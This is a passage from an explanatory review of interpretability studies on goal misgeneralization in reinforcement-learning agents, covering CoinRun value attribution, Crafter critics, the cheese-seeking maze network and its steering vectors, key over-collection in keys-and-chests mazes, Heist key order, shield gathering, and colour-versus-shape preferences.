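If the coin's attribution really is weaker in the modified levels, the early layers may activate the coin feature less when the coin is away from its usual surroundings, or the later layers may give the feature less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both. He also warned that feature labels can mislead. The researchers identify a feature from the images that activate it most, and coins can appear in most of those images even if the feature gives them only a small weight.

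A further explanation comes from the original study's observation that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by two points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point each for the coin and the wall, add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and two for the wall. These all give the same estimate in ordinary levels, so training doesn't favour any of them, and attribution shows whichever split the network happened to learn.

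Tests with misplaced coins can distinguish these divisions. If the coin contributes one point by itself, a coin in the middle of a level should raise the estimate by one point. The comparison of 950 images suggests that the coin alone adds close to zero, at least in the network of Koch and colleagues. A network might also respond mainly to a coin next to a wall, so that neither has the full effect alone. The false coin is consistent with this, since it was a yellow-brown shape beside a wall.

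Hilton's team also trained their network ten times as long, on a different version of the game, and gave it fewer convolutional layers. The two networks' value estimates may therefore have depended on the coin and the wall in different proportions. Repeating the 950-image comparison on the earlier network, with its grey squares in place, would show whether any real disagreement remains.

### Diamonds and pickaxes

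A value network can also fail to respond to an object because its training lacked variety. Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, has more variety than CoinRun. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

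In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on Crafter for 10 billion steps, then varied one thing at a time in the scene to see how the critic's estimate changed. In 3,483 situations where the agent was about to mine its first diamond, they compared the estimates with and without the diamond and the pickaxe, in all four combinations. The estimate was highest with both present in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from a random ranking. In a similar test, the critic rated a ripe plant above an unripe one, which the agent cannot yet eat, in 99.31% of cases.

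A critic could pass the diamond test by adding one fixed bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe, without having learned that the two work together. The rest of the study makes fixed bonuses less likely, because the critic it tested tends to lower its estimate as the agent acquires more items. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes for 89.1% of pairs. Each achievement gives reward only once and the network has no memory, so the inventory is the best available record of how much reward the agent has already collected.

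So the agent works to obtain tools even though owning them lowers the critic's estimate. Suppose the estimate is 5 before the agent makes a pickaxe and 4.2 afterwards. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the advantage of making it is 1 + 0.99 × 4.2 − 5 = 0.158, so training makes the action more probable. Someone who read the critic's estimates as the agent's preferences would wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes pickaxes.

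The contrast with CoinRun makes sense given what each agent saw in training. In Crafter, an agent can find a diamond before or after it has a pickaxe, so a critic that treated the two situations alike would make errors that training could correct. In CoinRun, a critic that ignored the coin and relied on the wall would make almost no extra errors during training.

### Which network holds the agent's values

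If valuing something means acting to bring it about, an agent's values depend on its policy, the network that chooses its actions. The CoinRun agent passes through the wall, so its policy is better evidence of its goal than the critic, whose value estimates peak at the wall. In Koch and colleagues' agent, the policy and the critic share the layers that process the image, so their disagreement arises in later layers.

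Even a good policy and a good critic can be expected to disagree, because they need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The policy only has to accept or reject the current part. The critic has to predict future reward, so it needs the number of parts left, which doesn't help the policy decide whether to accept the current one.

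The team found a similar division in agents trained on Procgen. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's features carried 20% less information about which level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, while the critic's carried 35% more. Information about which action the agent took between two consecutive moments was 23% higher in the actor and 48% lower in the critic. A critic can therefore encode many details about the world that don't affect what the agent does.

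The critic still affects the policy during training, because training compares the results of each action with the critic's estimate. If the CoinRun agent continued to train in levels with a passable wall, training would at first treat going through the wall as a mistake, and the policy might learn to stop there. But the critic would also keep learning, and its estimate at the wall would fall if the agent found no coin there.

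Garcin and colleagues found that separating the actor and critic networks increased the information about future reward in the actor's features by 37%, even though nothing trained the actor to predict reward. The increase came from observations that contained more of this information, not from the actor becoming better at extracting it. This suggests that the critic had influenced the policy to reach situations that were more informative for predicting future reward. A critic can therefore help determine what a policy learns to pursue, even if the two later disagree.

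The Crafter agent's policy and critic may both favor walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues report that 69% of the agent's episodes ended this way. Lava ends the episode without a negative reward, whereas starvation first reduces the agent's health and therefore its reward. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases, meaning that ending the episode had a higher estimated value than continuing. That percentage overstates the evidence for agreement, because the estimate stays close to zero for much of the later game and may often be slightly negative anyway. When the team added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

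The answer also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A chess program that searches through possible moves and uses a value network to compare the resulting positions acts directly on the network's estimates. An error in those estimates can change the move the program plays, and the network partly determines the program's goals.

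## A maze agent that seeks cheese and the top-right corner

The CoinRun agents mostly ran past the coins they had been rewarded for reaching in training. A related agent, trained to find cheese in mazes, pursues both the cheese and the top-right corner, where the cheese was during training. Researchers have found some of the numbers inside its network that steer it toward the cheese.

The agent plays Procgen's Maze, in which a mouse starts at the bottom left of a computer-generated maze and looks for cheese. The cheese can normally be anywhere, but in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues always put it in the top-right corner during training. When they put cheese at random spots in new mazes, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

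The team also trained agents on mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere within a square region at the top right, using a different size of region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in fully random mazes, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the team, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

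One possible reason is that the habit of heading up and to the right still earns reward when the cheese is placed within a larger region at the top right. In a big maze with a 5-by-5 region, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same for most of the way. But in the levels where Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese away from the corner altogether, heading to the corner earned no consistent reward.

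### Predicting which way the mouse will go

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent trained with the 5-by-5 region. At every step, its network receives an image of the whole maze, which 15 convolutional layers scan with small filters. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory. In unfamiliar mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right, and occasionally to neither.

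The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from any square to any other. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same at first and then split at what the team calls the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

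The team tried to improve on this guess with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The team started with eleven measurements and kept these three because their weights had the same sign in 2,000 repeated fits. All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances increases.

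| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Steps to cheese and straight line to cheese | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner and steps to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner and straight line to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

The full model reduces the error by 11 percentage points, from 28.6%. The agent's choice therefore depends on the layout of the maze, although predictions based on the three distances are still wrong for more than a sixth of the outcomes.

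### Why a straight line should not matter

Of two pieces of cheese the same number of steps away, the agent is more likely to go for the one that is closer in a straight line. Straight-line distance has a negative weight in the regression even when the number of steps is included. An agent that maximized discounted reward would consider only the number of steps, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. Cheese 20 steps away is worth the same whether it lies two squares away behind a wall or fifteen squares away along a winding corridor.

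Mini and colleagues describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness. This may be because convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image, so halfway through the network, a piece of cheese can affect only the activations for its own part of the maze. Cheese near the mouse in the image could then influence the mouse's next move through fewer computational steps, even when a wall makes the route long.

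But the evidence for this effect is weak. Adding the straight-line distance to the other two measurements raises accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of 1,048. The two distances to the cheese are also strongly correlated, which makes their separate weights hard to trust. When the team fitted the same model to 13 of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different regions, the straight-line weight was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one. The other two weights were negative for all 13.

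An earlier forum post from the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), presented the straight-line effect as a main result. A reader warned in the comments about correlated measurements, and the team ran further checks. A fourth measurement from the post turned out to be a statistical artifact. In a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance to the cheese did not improve the predictions in some regressions, and the team could not explain why.

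The effect of the number of steps is better established because the team tested it directly. They redrew the walls of a maze to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing either straight-line distance. The agent became far less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team then examined a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. When the researchers moved the cheese, a patch of activity visibly moved with it in 11 channels. Channel 55 was a clear example, with positive numbers where the cheese was and mostly negative numbers elsewhere.

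A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does. To test whether these 11 channels affect behavior, the team ran the network on maze A but replaced the channels' activations with those the network had computed for maze B. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the replacement should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in a different place, the agent should behave as if the cheese in maze A had moved to its location in maze B.

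Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed that action in 11%. The difference is good causal evidence that the agent uses the cheese location encoded in these channels. The 11% indicates that the channels also carry a little other information.

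A second measure gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected, but the effect is small. Averaging across squares may hide much of it, because most squares lie in corridors where the cheese's location hardly affects the best move. In a maze with 200 open squares, a change of 80 percentage points at three important junctions would raise the average by only 1.2 points. The team made a similar point about the measure but still found the numbers somewhat weaker than their hypothesis implied.

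### Redirecting the mouse with one number

If the agent heads for the location marked in channel 55, changing the mark should change its destination. The team set a single activation in that channel to +5.5, far above the channel's normal value of around 0.6 at the cheese, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching the edited activation.

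The edit did not work equally well everywhere. To measure its success, the team removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated how likely the agent was to take the direct route there:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct action at each of the n steps. The nth root gives a typical probability per step, so long and short routes can be compared. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

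An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 has only about a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move. At 0.695, the chance is about 2.6%. The chance of ever reaching the target is higher, because an agent can still arrive after a wrong turn or a pause. Success fell with the target's distance from the route between the start and the top-right corner, but the edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance.

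Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting and pursuing cheese that the team did not find. The agent also often ignores an edited number that marks a location far from the top right, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also changed the agent's behavior without choosing individual channels. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, with and without cheese, while the mouse was at the starting square. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every later step:

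v = A(cheese) − A(no cheese)

A′ = A + αv

Suppose the layer had only two activations, which were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector would be (1, 1). If the activations at a later square were (2, 5), setting α to −1 would change them to (1, 4). At the starting square, this subtraction exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. It may not do so at other squares, because the mouse's position also affects the activations, so it was unclear whether the method would work there.

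Subtracting the cheese vector worked in most mazes. In a sample of 100, this lowered the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent usually headed for the top right instead. A random vector of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the network. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more.

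Turner, who supervised the project, found a second vector by comparing the agent's activations in a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and in the same maze with that path walled off. He did this because Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when such a path existed. Adding this top-right vector drew the agent to the corner, including in mazes where it had previously stopped at a dead end lower on the right. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent avoid the corner.

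A top-right vector from one maze often worked in another, but a vector from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one. Turner also combined the two vectors, which made the agent ignore the cheese and increased its attraction to the corner.

The cheese vector also worked on the other agents from the original study, except the one trained with cheese only in the corner square. That agent never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The result for the agent with the 2-by-2 region was ambiguous because it rarely sought cheese.

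### Whether the channels hold a belief or a motive

The forum post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter objected that it might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, a hungry person who is given the wrong address for a restaurant will walk to the wrong place, but the false information doesn't change how hungry they are.

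Much of the evidence fits this objection. Adding the cheese vector has no effect, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented the strength of a desire for cheese, adding it should make the agent seek cheese more, and it should work wherever the cheese is. Subtracting the vector often produces the same behavior as removing the cheese from the picture, though the two differ in a few mazes. Mini and colleagues conclude that the subtraction probably removes the agent's ability to see cheese at a particular location.

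Similarly, the top-right vector could represent an open path to the corner, since it comes from a change in the walls. The team suggested that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But if it represents an open path, that would explain why subtracting it does nothing in a maze without one, just as adding the cheese vector does nothing when the network has already detected the cheese.

In the comments on their post, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues replied partly by defining "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Under this definition, changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location also changes part of its motivation. They added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that are not themselves motives, so each operation on its own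 will seem only to record a fact.

They also gave an empirical reason. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze. The team therefore thinks of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to a separate computation that leads the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler operations, but doubted that researchers could reliably control a more capable agent by editing its beliefs. Such an agent might make complicated plans, and it would be hard to work out which false belief would make it put the red balls in the blue basket, for example. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for a part of the network that allowed this kind of control. The team agreed, and replied that their main aim was to understand the structure of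 learned motivations.

The objection seems right about the channels themselves. They are best described as recording the location of the cheese, despite evidence that different channels feed different computations. But editing in a false record of cheese changes the agent's destination, whereas a false record of a wall would change its route. Later computations must therefore treat the marked location as somewhere to go.

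### Where the two targets compete

Another study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), examined those later computations. In the last convolutional layer, several channels correspond to directions of movement. The agent tends to move up when channel 121 is highly active and right when channel 73 is.

In mazes like those from training, these channels pointed to the cheese almost without exception. The study selected moments when the mouse was at a decision square and the total activity in channel 73 was above 30. With cheese in the training region, the mouse went right and the cheese lay that way in 98% of cases. With cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese lay that way in only 33% and the corner in the other 65%. (The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be closer to the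 cheese in the training-like mazes.)

To check that the upward signal affects behavior, the study set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40% before the edit. The edit helped in 15.7% of mazes and hurt in 3.5%.

The study's hypothesis is that many components each add weight to moving in a particular direction, some in response to the cheese and others in response to the corner, and that the final layers sum these contributions. If this is correct, how much the agent prefers the cheese to the corner depends on how strongly each target activates the directional channels. Changing those strengths while leaving the record of the cheese's location intact would test motivation more directly than moving the cheese signal.

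### Several goals or one conditional rule

In the maze study's interpretation, the agent has several goals whose influence depends on the situation. In one maze, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the top right, but in another it won't go even two squares out of its way for cheese that lies farther from the corner. A simpler agent that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounted both by the number of steps, would have no reason to accept the longer detour and refuse the shorter one.

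The agent's training helps explain this pattern. Every piece of cheese that earned a reward was near the top right, and cheese influences the agent's choice more when its position is more like those in training. "Cheese" and "corner" are approximate names for what the agent pursues, since it sometimes settles at a dead end well below the corner.

In the comments on the forum post, a defender of this interpretation argued that the case also counts against a common view of training, in which training selects the goals that maximize reward and the network's inductive biases only break ties between them. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, going to the corner does not maximize reward, so on that view the agent should have learned to go to the cheese every time. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such a strict view, since it would imply that training almost always produces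 networks that simply memorize their training data.

The argument depends on treating the corner as a separate goal. A conditional rule, such as "go up and right until the cheese is close, then go to the cheese", would earn full reward in the training mazes and produce much of the behavior seen in the new ones. The agent's full policy is therefore compatible with reward maximization in training, even though corner-seeking alone is not. Whether to call this one rule or two goals is partly a choice of description, but thinking in terms of two goals was useful in practice. It led the team to look for separate influences inside the network, and they could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner independently.

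Both targets are features of the world. The designers intended the agent to seek the cheese, and the corner is a proxy for it. The maze displays no score that could serve as a visible correlate of reward. Other combinations of targets are possible. Some agents pursue both keys and the chests they open, and the agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have goal objects with a fixed colour and a fixed shape.

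The post on directional channels offers what it calls a wild guess about how the maze agent acquired two targets. Early in training, the agent may have learned to go to the corner, which was usually close to the cheese, and only later to the cheese itself. Once it was succeeding in nearly every training maze, further training would have done little to remove the older habit. Researchers could test this guess on copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If the guess is right, early copies should head for the corner even when cheese is nearby, and only later copies should also be drawn to the cheese.

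## Agents that collect keys they do not need

The maze agent pursued the cheese and the corner, both places where it had found reward during training. An agent can also learn to pursue something that brings no reward itself and is useful only as a step towards getting reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues tested this with a maze of keys and chests, an idea they credit to Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while carrying a key, which uses up the key. It receives a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

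The agent can use every key in a training maze with four keys and eight chests, but only half the keys in a test maze with eight keys and four chests. In testing, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Its average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, although part of the drop could be due to a difference in how many chests could be opened.

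### What a spare key costs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, give a formula for the discounted return when each chest is worth 1:

R = γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + … + γ^(sₘ−1)

Here s₁ to sₘ are the steps at which the agent opens its m chests. Keys affect the return only by changing these steps.

Fetching a second key early can increase an agent's return. An agent with one key near two chests could open the first at step 10, go back for another key and open the second at step 40. With γ at 0.999, its return would be 0.991 + 0.962 = 1.953. If it first made a short detour for the second key and then opened the chests at steps 14 and 18, its return would be 0.987 + 0.983 = 1.970.

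A spare key has no such benefit. If the agent already has a key and the last chest is five steps away, going straight there is worth 0.996. Touring the maze for 60 steps to pick up the remaining keys lowers this to 0.938. The loss is small because both teams used a γ of 0.999. The tour would be worthwhile, even for a single key, to an agent that valued a key only about 6% as much as a chest. Collecting spare keys is therefore evidence of some attraction to keys, but not of a strong one. The loss is much larger if time runs out. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an episode lasts at most 128 steps, and an agent still collecting keys at that point loses the chest entirely.

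The usual training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. Since no agent could open more than three chests in a test maze, the researchers used the average number of keys in the inventory as a sign of over-collection. Agents carried more keys in the conditions where they earned less reward. The measure is imperfect because an agent may pick up a spare key that lies on its route without losing any reward.

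### Why keys may be easier to learn than chests

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent must pick up at least one key for every chest it opens. An untrained agent wandering around will also pick up its first key before it opens its first chest.

Training reinforces an unrewarded event through the critic's estimates of future reward, not through frequency alone. If the critic estimates the future reward at 2.0 just before the agent picks up a key and 2.9 just after, the pick-up earns zero reward but has an advantage of 0 + 0.999 × 2.9 − 2.0 = 0.897, so training makes it more probable. This helps the agent in the training mazes, where chests always outnumber keys, so neither the actor nor the critic is ever trained on a key with no chest left to open.

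The best strategy is also complicated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared 21,600 sequences of pick-ups and openings to calculate the highest possible return in a maze with three keys and ten chests, or the reverse. A much simpler strategy, going to the next key and opening chests along the way, earns nearly as much in many of the training mazes.

Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. An interest in keys may therefore have helped the agent learn to open chests.

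### Chasing the keys in the inventory

The screen shows the agent's collected keys in the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues noticed that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures, leaving chests unopened. The agent loses far more reward this way than by collecting spare keys, since it gets nothing for an unopened chest.

The inventory is a display and not an object in the maze, but it shows the keys the agent holds, not its reward. The agent's attraction to it is therefore not clear evidence of attraction to a reward correlate. A picture of a key appears when the agent picks one up, which brings no reward, and disappears when the agent opens a chest, which brings reward. An agent that had learned to seek the change that accompanies reward would try to make the pictures disappear by opening chests. A displayed score that rises with each reward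 would be a better test of attraction to a reward correlate.

More probably, the agent heads for anything that looks like a key. Its convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, so a key in the inventory can activate the same features as a key in the maze. The agent had little chance to learn the difference in training, where keys were scarce and it could soon use each one to open a chest. In the test mazes, the inventory filled up as the agent cleared the maze of keys.

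The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues puts the inventory in a separate input channel, so a carried key does not look like a key in the maze. Their agents still collected too many keys, so over-collection does not depend on confusion about the display. An experimenter could test why agents chase the keys shown in the inventory by replacing those pictures with a number, or by drawing a key outside the maze that is not part of the inventory. Langosco and colleagues report neither test, nor how often the chasing occurred.

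### The blue key first

In the original Heist game, a level can have up to three locks, and the agent must collect and use the blue key, then the green, then the red, before it can reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis supervised by Jonathan Shock at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on this game for about 800 million steps.

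The researcher built a maze with four arms and no locks, and put either a key or the gem in each arm, varying the arrangement. The agent could have gone directly to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

The researcher then looked for the source of this preference. In the cheese-seeking agent, particular channels had tracked the single target, but in the Heist agent the four objects shared channels. The researcher recorded the network's activations on four walks down the same corridor, each with a different object at the end. A channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same pattern for every object, but at a different level. The correlations between these patterns averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

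If the level of activation indicates the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change it. In a late convolutional layer, conv4a, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate. The gem was harder to select. An edit to the first layer sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time, but no offset in conv4a did so more than 3% of the time. It is also hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

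The activations suggest a partial explanation. They were large and negative in the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and moved close to zero around each object once the agent had collected it. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 early in the level to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number may therefore make the start of a level resemble a later stage, when the agent would seek the green key. This doesn't explain why subtracting a number leads the agent to the red key, which the researcher is still unsure about.

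The researcher tested whether the negative values guide the agent by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although every path was open. It avoided the zeroed arms regardless of which objects were in them, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to cause this. These activations therefore seem to mark where the agent should go rather than which object is there. The thesis summary also describes the negative values as suppressing future targets, but that fits the test less well, since removing the suppression should attract the agent to the zeroed arms.

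Probes showed how well each layer encoded the current target and the direction of movement.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researcher concludes that the network first identifies the target and then computes how to reach it. The target figures support this, but the direction figures fit it less well, since conv3a scores slightly higher than fc1. The low scores are also hard to interpret. Some individual channels in conv1a detect the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy, so the layer's overall score of 20% does not mean it lacks information about the objects.

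The researcher also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, to see whether each object would get its own feature. Single features could still redirect the agent to several objects, but most of these edits required activations well above the 99.9th percentile of normal values. The uniform offsets also push the network into unusual states. Zero is within the normal range, so the zeroing test is the better causal evidence. All of these results come from one game and a network with 5 convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, and most come from a single saved copy of that network.

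### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues found that an agent can create the unfamiliar situation itself. Their agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster hits it. Shields bring no reward, but when a monster hits the agent while it is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

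The team trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields. They collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix the problem. Those agents had experienced a grid without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

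The 25-step agents had some evidence of the true goal, since they received a reward for every apple and never for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in such short episodes. The agents gathered too many shields, though they did not ignore apples. The result is fairly reliable because Shah and colleagues did ten training runs for each episode length, discarded the best and worst, and averaged the other eight.

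### Valued means and habits of sequence

An agent could collect useless keys because it values keys for their own sake, or because it is repeating a sequence of steps that worked in training. The first explanation fits the keys-and-chests agent better. An agent that habitually alternated between keys and chests would open a chest after each key, but this one collected every key before opening the last chest.

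The Heist agent seems to act more out of habit. If it valued keys in general, it should have divided its first choices among the three colours when nothing was locked, but it nearly always started with blue, as every training level with a blue key had required. An attraction to blue keys in particular would also explain its first choice, but the researcher reports a bias towards the whole order, from blue to green to red to gem. The shield-gathering agents had no fixed order to repeat, and seem to have learned to collect shields without fully learning that this is useful only while there are monsters.

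Behavior alone may not show whether an agent values keys or follows a rigid rule such as "if a key is in view, go to it". Testing agents with longer detours to reach a key would help, because an agent that weighs keys against chests should eventually give up on the key, while one following a rigid rule should keep going. Neither team working on keys and chests reports this test.

Spare keys and surplus shields bring no reward, so an agent that accurately pursued the reward signal would not collect them. The results therefore support the view that these agents learned to pursue objects in the world. An agent might still be pursuing reward, however, and wrongly expect a spare key to lead to some. An experimenter could test this by removing all the chests from the maze. If the agent still made long detours for keys, it would be less likely that it was collecting them because it expected to open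 chests.

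## Predicting which colours and shapes an agent will pursue

The coin and the cheese looked the same in testing as in training, so those experiments cannot show which part of an object's appearance attracted the agent. Suppose an agent trains only on yellow diagonal lines and must then choose between a red diagonal line, which has the same shape, and a yellow gem, which has the same colour. The training reward doesn't determine which one it should pursue.

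In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues gave a maze agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to pass through the line to get there. Both objects were placed at random, as the line had been in training, so position could not serve as a proxy the way the top-right corner did for the cheese. The team counts the result as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines, since designers who wanted yellow things would have been satisfied with the agent.

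### How the agent sees a yellow line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce this result and noticed that the agent often could not see the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in a 25-by-25 maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished from the small picture about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An object that remained visible covered between one and four pixels, which is hardly enough to tell a line from a gem. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of a preference for colour, since an agent that cannot see the red line may reach the gem simply because it is the only object in view.

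To remove this problem, the two researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on 1,000 levels. An agent heading for a yellow line happened to step on an invisible object first in about 20% of levels, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counted as a full preference.

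Most of these agents also strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape would not explain this change, because neither line was yellow.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how computers store colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the network receives them as three separate images, or channels. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue. On a black background, the objects look like this:

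| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and each earns full reward. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem instead. It can see both the gem and a green line, and the researchers hypothesise that it prefers the line when it has to choose between them. Since the two objects are equally bright in the green channel, it presumably chooses by shape. So an agent that seems to favour colour in one test may favour shape when it can see both objects.

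The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, which are brighter in some channels than in others. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as if they used both channels. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones also accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

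The rest of the variation needs another explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. Another group of 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to share a preference, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not say why. Perhaps some had also learned that the goal is dark in the green channel, which would make them less likely to choose a yellow line, since yellow is bright in that channel.

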